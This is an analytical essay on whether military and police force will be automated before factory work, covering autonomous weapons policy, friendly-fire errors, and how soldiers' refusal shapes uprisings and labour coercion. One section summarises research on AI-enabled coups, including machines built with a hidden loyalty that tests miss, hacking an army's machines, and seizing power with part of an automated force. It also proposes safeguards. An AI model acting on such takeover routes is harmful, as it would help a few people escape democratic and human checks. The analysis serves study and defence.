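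Tear gas is a weak threat because h is small, so people with a serious grievance may put up with it. It is also indiscriminate, since someone trying to leave breathes the same gas as someone throwing stones. A government could raise h by arming its drones with bullets or explosives, and many people would go home. But shooting into a crowd also kills people who are leaving, and it may bring their families onto the streets the next day.

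Police have also used a remotely driven machine to kill. In Dallas in 2016, a gunman killed five officers and barricaded himself in a building. After hours of failed negotiation, police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive and detonated the explosive beside him. They killed him instead of forcing him to surrender or capturing him, because the robot let them do it without endangering another officer.

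In 2022, the American company Axon proposed putting Tasers on drones, which might have let a machine stop somebody without killing them. It paused the project after most of its ethics board resigned. Even if the drone had worked, an officer would still have had to handcuff the person it stunned.

### Searching, arresting and guarding

How well a machine can enforce a demand depends on whether it can detect obedience and on what someone must do after people obey.

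| Demand | How a camera can show whether people obey | Work that still needs hands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out of this area | Anyone in view has disobeyed | Almost none, apart from servicing the machines |
| Leave this town | Movement shows that somebody has stayed, but people can hide | Helping or carrying those who can't leave by themselves |
| Come out and surrender | People come out with empty hands, though they may have hidden weapons | Searching, treating and guarding prisoners |
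| Hand over a wanted man | It can't, unless he comes outside | Searching houses and arresting him |
| Go back to work and do the job properly | It can show attendance, but not always effort or sabotage | Inspecting the work and removing people who refuse |

A machine can easily keep people out of an area by threat, as on the Korean border, because people leave or stay away without having to be physically moved. Cameras and automated guns could similarly keep prisoners inside a fence, replacing some of the guards in towers. Guards would still have to search new arrivals, separate prisoners who were fighting, and take sick prisoners to hospital.

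Russia has used both methods to expel Ukrainians. On the Ukrainian-held bank of the Dnipro, drone crews drove out residents regardless of who they were. In the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region, the authorities wanted to remove particular people, including those they accused of opposing the war. The UN commission reports that officials and soldiers there arrested people, searched their homes, took their documents and detained them. In 2022 and 2023 they brought some to a checkpoint and ordered them to walk 10 to 15 km through a dangerous zone to Ukrainian lines. In 2024 and 2025 they drove others to the Georgian border. Drones could have made the whole district too dangerous to live in, but to expel selected families and keep their neighbours, the authorities needed people who could find those families and enter their homes.

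## Limits other than dexterity: permission, error and loyalty

People will keep making arrests and searching houses until robots have much better hands. Firing a border gun or hitting a truck with a drone takes almost no dexterity, yet people still decide when nearly all of these weapons fire. If the obstacles to removing people from that decision are as hard to overcome as robots' difficulty handling cables, there is no reason to expect force to be automated before factory work.

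### What American policy requires

The United States does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, though many people believe it does and officials sometimes encourage the belief. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive's text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets a looser standard, requiring designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could arguably meet that standard by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each target. Breaking Defense quoted a statement made around the 2023 release that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon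 system".

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before the armed forces receive it. Developers must test it against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request input from an operator.

Supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack are exempt from the senior review, provided they target objects and not people. The directive doesn't prohibit a sentry gun that shoots intruders by itself, but such a gun would need senior approval. Mines aren't covered by the directive. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the 2023 revision was meant to "give a green light" to commanders and project managers. Outsiders can't tell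 how often officials refuse approval, because the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon when DefenseScoop (2023) asked.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version by 3 September 2026, so the 2023 text may already be out of date. The memorandum also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid use of AI. A rule that a president can have rewritten in 90 days is a much weaker obstacle than a missing skill, such as the touch a robot needs to seat a USB-C plug.

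### Two more years of talks

Beyond the general laws of war, international law sets no firmer limit for now. On 21 November 2026 the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons ended their review conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 member states can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

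The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting defended this as a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as happened with anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Compliance would also be harder to check than it is for mines. Inspectors can count mines in a depot, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may differ only by a software setting from one that doesn't.

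### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A software supplier can also try to set limits. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Congressional Research Service reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it.

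In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

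The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The June memorandum addresses the same concern by barring any company from having the power to disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Exceptions can last at most a year. The White House also wants models from several suppliers, so that no single supplier is indispensable.

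A supplier's refusal probably matters least for the weapons themselves. An army can get computers and software like those in the drones at Zaporizhzhia without a leading AI company's help. Refusal matters more for the desk work behind a strike, where large models sort intelligence and suggest targets. Even there, the company may not know what its model is doing. Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of the targeting system the United States used against Iran in a war that began the day after Trump's order.

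### Two aircraft in 2003

Anthropic said it refused because current systems make too many mistakes. Air defence has a long record of such mistakes because its targets arrive too fast for much human thought. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The British military inquiry found that the Patriot's software had misidentified the jet as a missile homing in on radar. The jet did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they relied on the software's identification.

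American commanders then told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April a battery's screen showed an incoming missile that didn't exist, and the crew was ordered to make the launchers ready. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the system was in automatic-fire mode, so it launched as soon as the crew obeyed. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. People were in the loop both times but didn't prevent the deaths.

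The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft. That is less than one mistake per 20,000 flights, a far lower error rate than any assembly robot achieves, but nearly one in five of the eleven targets hit were friendly. Even a very low error rate can kill many people on the same side when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

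### The school in Minab

During the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Maven, an AI system from the software company Palantir that helps find and sort targets, had helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

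Much remains unknown, including whether software proposed the school as a target and whether anyone compared it with recent images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

If the intelligence was out of date, people working without AI might have chosen the same building. The software's contribution may then have been speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Nobody has published how many people checked them. If twenty teams had shared the work, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, which might be enough to look at a fresh photograph but not to investigate any doubts.

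Minab was a case of automated office work, which can cause deaths even when a person still approves the strike. No one has shown that a weapon chose its own target there.

### Who pays for a mistake

How far the risk of error keeps people in armies depends on how much weight a government chooses to give the victims of wrongful strikes. Error seems a much stronger reason to keep people in armies than in factories, because nobody can undo a wrongful strike.

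Suppose a machine saves its owner *s* each time it acts, but makes mistakes more often than a person by a margin *d*, and each mistake costs the owner *L*. On cost alone, the machine is worth using if *dL* is less than *s*. In a factory where *s* is $1 and *L* is $20, the robot can fail up to five percentage points more often than a worker. Suppose automating a strike saves $500. If the army treats a wrongful death as a loss of $10 million, it can accept only one extra mistake in 20,000 strikes. If it counts only a $5,000 payment to the family, it can accept one in ten. American condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan were usually a few thousand dollars.

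Armies do suffer some of the harm directly. The Patriot killed airmen on its own side. Gallego (2026), a US senator, pointed out in a letter about the new directive that an accident could also lose American forces their access to an ally's bases or airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to use deception to make hastily fielded weapons cause such an accident. Armies may be more careful to avoid friendly fire than to avoid harming foreign civilians, because they lose more from friendly fire.

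The margin *d* could also be negative, because a machine can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot in self-defence. The June memorandum predicts that AI will reduce harm to civilians. AI might do so where recognising the target is the main difficulty, but a machine following an outdated list would still hit the wrong building, however accurate its aim.

### Is war too disorderly to automate?

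Jon Lindsay makes the most thorough case against expecting force to be automated early. He argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI only makes predictions, and that predictions are useful only with good data and agreement about how to act on them. Companies have both because laws, standards and routines keep their business orderly. In war, the enemy lies and changes tactics, and people on the same side disagree about the aim. Lindsay therefore expects AI to do best in the parts of an army that most resemble civilian life, such as logistics and personnel.

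Lindsay tests this against eight conditions for automation drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Only the last condition concerns dexterity. The table applies all eight to three jobs. Its entries are rough judgements, not Lindsay's.

| Condition | Shooting down a missile aimed at a ship | Fitting a car's wiring harness | Patrolling an occupied town |
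| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plenty of data | Some, mostly from tests | Little on touch | Little |
| Clear goals and feedback | Yes | Yes | No |
| No need for wide background knowledge | Mostly | Yes | No |
| No need to explain each decision | Not at the time | Yes | No |
| Tolerance for error | Low near friendly aircraft | Yes, with inspection | Depends on the army |
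| A task that changes slowly | Mostly | Until the next model | No |
| No special dexterity or mobility | Yes | No | No |

The harness is hard to automate mainly because of dexterity and data. A breakthrough in robot hands could allow it to be automated within a few years, but would leave most of the problems of automating a patrol unsolved. For jobs like patrolling, Lindsay's argument is a good reason to expect factories to be automated first.

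The objection that combat is too disorderly to automate is much weaker for missile defence, and Lindsay accepts that combat is sometimes orderly enough. Almost nothing else near a ship moves like a missile diving at it. If the ship detects the missile 6 km away and it flies at 300 metres a second, the crew have 20 seconds to respond. Navies have let supervised guns fire automatically in such cases for decades. The Harpy works because radars emit signals it can home in on, and terminal guidance works, within limits, because someone has already picked the target. In each of these tasks, physics or an earlier human decision removes most of the disorder.

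Data is also less scarce than when Lindsay wrote in 2023. He described war as a rare event that gives AI few chances to learn, but Ukraine's drone units now upload video of every hit. He also drew on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the planned American shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas objected that nobody could test the shield's software in realistic conditions before the one war it was meant for. He argued that military software becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, and that a nuclear exchange lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Programmers do have time to correct cheap drones, because the drones fail in the field every day and each failure can inform the next one built.

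Lindsay's prediction that AI would make armies more dependent on people has held up better, as the growth of Ukraine's drone units suggests.

Lindsay's argument also favours early automation of force used at home, where conditions are usually more orderly than on a battlefield. A government has registers of its citizens, cameras on fixed posts and maps of every street, and its officials may agree about whom they regard as enemies. Lindsay considers surveillance and censorship for internal security an especially promising use of AI, particularly in authoritarian states. This automates the watching and sorting that lead to an arrest, but an officer still has to make the arrest in person.

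### Reasons to automate anyway

Armies are under pressure to automate even where automation works poorly. Jamming gives an advantage to drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. A shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure. A factory that can't find workers can turn down orders, but armies like South Korea's and Ukraine's may have to choose between an unreliable machine and an undefended position.

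Fear of falling behind can make a government automate before it wants to. The June memorandum justifies faster adoption by describing competitors who use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Two rivals might both prefer that people approve every strike, but if neither can check the other's software, each has reason to worry that its own operators will be too slow, and to remove them before the other does. Keeping human approval is easier against a weaker enemy, or when the few seconds it takes don't matter.

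The Pentagon is also creating an organisation with a permanent interest in uncrewed weapons. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, set 7 January as the deadline for nominating its commander. The team setting up the command is to consult Congress by the end of December about special powers to buy equipment. If legislation doesn't follow, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. The command will give advocates of drones a four-star officer of their own, after years of having to persuade services whose senior officers made their careers in aircraft, ships and tanks.

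None of this shows that the machines work. Lindsay warns that defence companies and military services both gain by overselling AI and playing down the human work behind it. He also suspects that sending robots is a poor way to show resolve, since a state that sends only machines hasn't shown that it is willing to lose anyone. Its enemy may prolong the war or attack civilians to test whether it is. A ruler facing an uprising has less trouble showing resolve, because everyone knows how much he stands to lose.

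### What a ruler would pay for obedience

Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and the government sent in soldiers under other commanders. If more generals had refused, the leadership might have fallen. A ruler who remembers such cases has a reason to buy armed machines even if they don't save on wages.

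A firm compares a robot mainly with the worker it replaces. If the worker costs $10,000 a year and the robot does the same job for $15,000, a firm that buys the robot will lose business to rivals that don't. Avoiding strikes is also worth some money, but often not much. If a firm has 10,000 workers and a 5% chance each year of a strike that costs it $20 million, its expected loss is $1 million a year, or $100 per worker, so it should pay at most $10,100 a year for each robot.

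A ruler's guards protect something far more valuable to him than a year's output. If *N* guards each cost *w* a year, staying in power is worth *V* to the ruler, and machines would reduce his yearly chance of losing it by Δ, he should be willing to pay up to

w + ΔV/N

for each guard replaced. Suppose he has 10,000 guards at $10,000 each, values his position at $20 billion, and expects machines to cut his yearly risk of overthrow from 3% to 1%. The second term comes to $40,000, so he would pay up to $50,000 to replace a guard who costs $10,000. He can pay with taxes, and no competitor will undercut him. Armed machines could therefore spread among guards while they were still too expensive and unreliable for a factory to want.

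These figures are invented, and governments have little reason to admit such a motive, so direct evidence is scarce. But rulers have long paid for troops who were less likely to sympathise with a crowd. French kings employed Swiss guards, and Bahrain has recruited many of its police and soldiers from abroad. In a 1999 study of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, the political scientist James Quinlivan described other methods, including giving key posts to relatives and building a second army to watch the first.

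These methods also limit what a ruler would pay for machines. If doubling the guards' pay bought the same loyalty for an extra $10,000 per guard, he would have no reason to spend $40,000 on machines. Higher pay isn't a perfect solution, because well-paid guards may still refuse orders when their own relatives are in the crowd. Machines may be imperfect too, since replacing half the guards might not reduce the risk at all if the other half could still bring him down.

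A machine's obedience also depends on who controls it. To turn a human army against the ruler, a plotter has to win over many officers, any of whom might report him. If all the guns run the same software, one technician with the right access might switch them off or aim them at the palace. A foreign manufacturer might be able to do the same from abroad. In that case Δ is negative, and the ruler would be safer with human soldiers. He could guard against a lone traitor by requiring several officers to authorise every command, but then any one of them could refuse.

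## What would follow if soldiers were replaced before workers

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines while factories still ran on human labour would no longer need soldiers to obey him, but he would still need workers. How much power ordinary people would keep depends partly on where their power comes from now. Noah Smith has argued since 2013 that much of it comes from guns.

### The age of the gun

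In *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven't seen in 700 years* (2013), an article for the news site Quartz, Smith imagined a nobleman in 1400 who had trained for war all his life, and a farmer who shot him off his horse after two weeks' practice with a gun. Because guns were cheap and easy to learn, success in war came to depend on motivating large numbers of ordinary people rather than on the loyalty of a few trained nobles. Bombers and tanks can kill infantry, but they are so expensive to use that guerrillas with AK-47s can still deter rich countries from long wars, which Smith called "People Power".

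Smith expected that once autonomous drones became cheaper than infantry at any scale, a small group that owned them could ignore what everyone else thought. The usual answer to mass unemployment is to tax the owners of robots and pay an income to the people the robots put out of work, but owners with their own army could refuse to pay. Smith compared such a society with Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, whose governments get most of their income from natural resources and go to great lengths to prevent rebellion.

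The bleakest version of his scenario has robot servants as well as robot guards, so machines must have taken over both production and force. If machines have taken over only force, the people inside the gates still need the people outside to grow food and make things.

By 2025 Smith considered his forecast "utterly vindicated" by the war in Ukraine. The drones there don't yet meet his own condition, since people still choose nearly all the targets. In his later essay for Noahpinion, he writes less about tyranny and more about competition between states. He expects war to require more machinery and expertise and fewer people. He also observes that new weapons led to the largest wars only after societies had reorganised to use them. Firearms were common by the 1400s, but armies of hundreds of thousands appeared only in the 1600s, after states had learned to collect more tax and borrow more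 from banks.

That history complicates his earlier argument. Smith cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that gunpowder wars created the modern state because only regimes that built bureaucracies to raise money survived. Guns therefore strengthened kings long before they helped ordinary people. Louis XIV had hundreds of thousands of soldiers and no elected parliament, and most European men could not vote until the nineteenth or early twentieth century. Commoners also sometimes beat noblemen without guns. Swiss peasants defeated mounted knights at Morgarten in 1315 with halberds and other hand weapons.

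Mass armies with guns have also served autocracies. Smith concedes this for the Soviet Union and Mao's China, but replies that their rulers still had to win people over, and that the regimes became less horrible once people "wised up". That last claim fits the history poorly. The worst terror eased after Stalin died in 1953 and after Mao died in 1976, and in both countries the changes came from inside the ruling party. North Korea has roughly a million soldiers, yet its regime has relaxed very little.

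Smith's case is stronger for the age of conscription. Kulveit and colleagues, who also draw on Tilly, argue that a state that needed motivated soldiers from the general population had reason to educate people and extend their rights. Swedish campaigners for the vote demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was conscripting men too young to vote. These people gained influence because the state needed them as soldiers, and a state with an automated army wouldn't need them, even if every citizen kept a rifle at home.

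### Coups without soldiers

A government that relies on human soldiers and police risks having its orders refused. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it also can't do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits, because its forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Replacing them with machines would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance might even let a government break up a protest before it grew so large that someone had to decide whether to shoot.

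Forethought applies similar reasoning to coups. Anyone planning a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Engineers could, however, build armed machines to obey one person. Heads of state might demand this openly, since they often formally command the armed forces and can present it as ordinary discipline. A developer might also give the machines a hidden loyalty that tests don't detect.

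The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, explained why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. In Singh's account, soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so plotters seize a radio station, announce that they have won, and rely on nobody contradicting them. Davidson suggests that 10% of an automated force could be enough if the other 90% did nothing. A precautionary rule that made military machines stand still during a constitutional crisis would therefore help whoever controlled the 10%.

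A coup by a minority of the army can also fail, as one did in Turkey in 2016. The plotters made a newsreader on state television announce that they had taken power. President Erdoğan then appeared on another channel by video call and asked people to go out into the streets, and the coup collapsed within a day. Some of the plotters' soldiers lost heart. With machines in their place, the plotters would have avoided that problem, but they would still have had to deal with the rest of the army.

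Forethought's report assumes throughout that AI can control robots good enough to replace both soldiers and manual labourers, and it doesn't predict that force will be automated first. But most of the routes to power it describes would also work in a country whose factories still relied on human workers.

| Route to power | Does it need armed machines already in state service? | Does it need automated factories? |
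| --- | --- | --- |
| A leader orders machines that openly obey him to seize power | Yes | No |
| A developer uses machines with a hidden loyalty | Yes | No |
| A plotter hacks the army's machines | Yes | No |
| Someone secretly builds a private robot army | No | Yes |
| A leader uses AI for strategy, propaganda and surveillance in a more conventional takeover | No | No |

Building a secret army would require automated factories, because human workers would notice what they were making. In Forethought's example, a company executive already owns a huge workforce of general-purpose robots and orders them to make tiny drones. The three routes that use the state's own forces require machines that can do a soldier's work without a crew, which no army has in 2026.

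Seizing power is also easier than governing. Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government after discontent spread through much of society, because the country couldn't function well without the cooperation of the people who were discontented. He thinks powerful AI could remove this obstacle by replacing anyone who refused to cooperate. If force is automated before production, AI can't yet replace the people who work in workshops and power stations, so a regime with a robot army could still fail as Ghana's did.

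Forethought proposes dividing command of the machines among many officers, requiring several people to approve large operations, and buying from more than one supplier. It also suggests, more tentatively, barring autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an insurrection. This rule would preserve soldiers' power to refuse even in an otherwise automated army. The government would have to keep enough soldiers to put down an insurrection without the machines, and it might abandon the rule if one began.

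### How often soldiers decide the outcome

If soldiers rarely affect the outcome of an uprising, replacing them would matter less than these arguments suggest. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth assembled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. They counted large-scale breakdowns in carrying out the government's orders as defections, but not routine desertion.

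Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Security forces defected in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. With other factors controlled for, defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed but had no statistically significant effect on violent campaigns.

The figure of 46 comes from a model of relative odds, so it doesn't mean that the probability of success was 46 times as high. If a campaign has one chance in three of succeeding without defections, its odds are 1 to 2. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 23 to 1, or a chance of about 96%. The estimate rests on only 94 nonviolent campaigns, so its exact size is uncertain.

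A rough calculation shows how much machines might change. If 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded and 52% of those successes involved defections, then about 28% of all nonviolent campaigns won with defections and 25% won without them. If machines had replaced the soldiers, and every campaign that won with defections had lost instead, the success rate would have fallen from 53% to about 25%, close to that of violent campaigns.

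The real loss could be smaller because some soldiers change sides only when the government is already falling, and Singh's account of coups suggests that many would wait. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data can't establish causes because it doesn't record the order of events. The loss could also be larger, because a ruler who expects his soldiers to refuse may never order them to shoot, and the protesters' victory then counts as one without defections.

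The data probably leave out movements that were crushed at the start, as the researchers acknowledge, and this would make protest look more effective than it is. Later critics questioned the division into violent and nonviolent campaigns. In 2018 the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns had included riots, and they found that rioting was associated with political liberalisation. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded. These findings weaken the case for strict nonviolence more than they weaken the case that soldiers' choices matter.

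Soldiers may be more likely to defect when they know people in the crowd. A summary of the 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works* reports defections in 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns. It adds that a movement with varied members is more likely to include people with personal ties to the security forces. A machine has no such ties, so a larger crowd wouldn't make it any more likely to refuse an order.

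Crowds can also win against soldiers who do shoot. In November 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a funeral procession in Dili, the capital of occupied East Timor. A British film-maker's footage of the massacre caused outrage abroad. East Timorese activists then took their campaign to foreign capitals and to Indonesia itself, where they worked with opponents of President Suharto. The US Congress cut off funding for training Indonesian officers in 1992. After Suharto fell in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum, and East Timor became independent in 2002. Machines could have fired on the procession as the soldiers did, but they could not have prevented the change of government in Jakarta.

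### What each order takes away

In the Iranian revolution, workers refused to work and the army eventually refused to keep defending the government. Automation could remove both kinds of refusal. Troops fired on crowds in Tehran in September 1978, but the protests continued. That autumn, oil workers went on strike and cut off much of the Shah's income. A military government pressured them to return, and output partly recovered before they struck again. On 11 February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the monarchy fell.

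If machines had replaced the Shah's army, they could have stayed on the streets, but the oil workers would still have stopped the oil. The Shah would then have had to live on his reserves, give the workers what they wanted, or force them to work. Automating the oilfields instead would have protected his income, but the army could still have declared itself neutral.

Soldiers who refuse to fire can save a crowd the same afternoon, whereas a strike may take weeks to hurt a government. Protesters are therefore in more immediate danger if force is automated before production. In the longer run, though, they have an advantage because the ruler still needs a healthy and reasonably skilled population to pay for his machines. They would lose that advantage if production were automated first.

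A government with automated factories and human soldiers would resemble the oil-funded states that Kulveit and colleagues discuss. These states depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them, and they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Soldiers in such a country could still refuse to fire, but they might be almost the only people the ruler had to please. They could use this position to enrich themselves or take power, and would protect the public only as long as they sympathised with it.

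### When cheap force means forced labour

Workers might not be safe even if nobody could replace them, as a model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) suggests. In the model, an employer offers a worker a contract and also pays for "guns", which stand for anything that makes it more painful to refuse, from armed guards to confiscated identity papers. If she refuses, she gets ū − g, where ū is the value of her best alternative and g is the harm done by the guns. If she accepts, she chooses her effort, a, which is the probability that the work succeeds, and the employer pays her only if it does.

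The contract has to be worth at least ū − g to her, or she will run away. Each extra unit of g therefore lets the employer cut the payment for success by one unit. This saves more money if the work succeeds often, so employers who want high effort also use more coercion. They add guns until the cost of a little more equals the saving:

ηχ′(g) = a

Here η is the general cost of coercion, and χ′(g) is how steeply the cost rises as the employer uses more. As a simple example, suppose χ′(g) = g and a = 0.6. The employer chooses g = 6 when η is 0.1, and g = 12 if cheap drones halve η to 0.05. A worker whose alternative is worth 20 is then left with 8 instead of 14. In the full model she also works harder, which raises g a little further.

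Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that cheaper coercion always makes the worker worse off, and that coercion lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer. They also find that employers use more coercion when the product is worth more, and less when workers have better alternatives. So being needed doesn't by itself protect workers, and if they have nowhere else to go, it gives employers more reason to coerce them.

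Serfdom in Europe declined after some labour shortages and tightened after others. It declined in Western Europe after the Black Death, but when populations later fell in Eastern Europe, landlords tightened it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that scarcity encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, and discourages it by improving workers' alternatives. Western serfs could escape to towns that needed labour. Eastern towns were fewer and weaker, and Western buyers wanted Eastern grain, so the price effect was probably stronger there.

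Workers' ability to keep their bargaining power under an automated army would therefore depend heavily on whether they could leave. Machines are well suited to stopping people at a fence. East Germany lost around three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In the 1970s it also mounted tens of thousands of automatic devices along its border with West Germany, which fired metal fragments at anyone who disturbed a wire. For more than a decade these weapons helped keep workers in a country where people still did most of the factory work. East Germany had removed them by 1984. The regime fell in 1989, after Hungary had opened its border to Austria and East German security forces had let a huge protest march pass through Leipzig.

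Employers can also close off workers' alternatives inside a country. Dippel, Greif and Trefler, in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, studied 14 sugar-growing islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. In their model, plantation owners lobby for policies such as evicting and jailing people who farm small plots without permission, because people who can't live off their own plots have to accept lower wages on the plantations. In Smith's imagined future, robot swarms similarly keep the poor away from every farm and mine. Drones could do this part of the work early, since it only involves keeping people off land.

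How easily workers can be coerced also depends on the kind of work they do. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers have little reason to learn skills that make them more productive for their employer, because the employer would respond with more coercion. They may even have a reason to sabotage the employer's equipment. This may help explain why, as the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea observed, slavery was more common in work that demanded effort than in work that demanded care. Much of the work that robots still can't do, such as seating connectors and repairing machines, demands care, so the people who do it may also be harder to coerce.

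This protection has limits. Nazi Germany forced concentration camp prisoners to do the complicated work of assembling V-2 rockets underground. Some prisoners sabotaged the rockets, and the guards hanged those they suspected. The regime got thousands of rockets, many of them faulty, and thousands of prisoners died. A ruler who accepts losses like these can force people to do careful work if he has enough inspectors, and AI could make inspection cheaper.

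The model also treats each worker as acting alone, so it does not cover strikes. A ruler can threaten 10,000 strikers with drones, but if he kills the engineers who run the power grid, he also loses their knowledge. Drones give him less power over workers who take years to train than over workers he could replace within a week.

### Drones in rebel hands

Drones are much less useful to a ruler if his opponents also have them. Small drones seem rather like guns by Smith's own test, because they are cheap and quick to learn. If cheap weapons that need little training gave ordinary people power after 1400, small drones might do so again.

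Drones have already helped weaker forces. Hamas used small drones to knock out Israel's border guns, and Smith notes that Ukrainian drones have damaged the oil industry of Russia, a much larger country. Syrian rebels flew home-built drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, though his army was already so weak that it collapsed within two weeks. In Myanmar, opponents of the 2021 coup attacked army posts with modified commercial drones.

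But governments can buy drones too, and usually more of them. The army in Myanmar later acquired many drones and jammers and retook some of the ground it had lost. In late 2021 imported drones helped the Ethiopian government stop Tigrayan rebels advancing towards the capital. Rebels may benefit most before a government adapts. After that, they need a steady supply of parts and new radios, which is easier to arrange with a friendly country across the border. If war becomes as dependent on machinery as Smith expects, the advantage should move further towards whoever has factories or rich allies.

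A ruler who depends on human workers also has more to defend than rebels do, because he has to keep refineries, railways and power stations running and they only have to break them. A stock of drones large enough to control unarmed crowds for years might not protect all these places from attack. Rebels too weak to govern the country themselves could therefore still make it very costly to rule.

Replacing soldiers before workers would not necessarily give power back to the public. An army of riflemen needs many willing people, so its size partly reflects how much support it has. A small group with money and a workshop can fly many drones, and would need even fewer people if the drones became autonomous. Mexican drug cartels already drop explosives from drones, and have used them to drive villagers from their homes.
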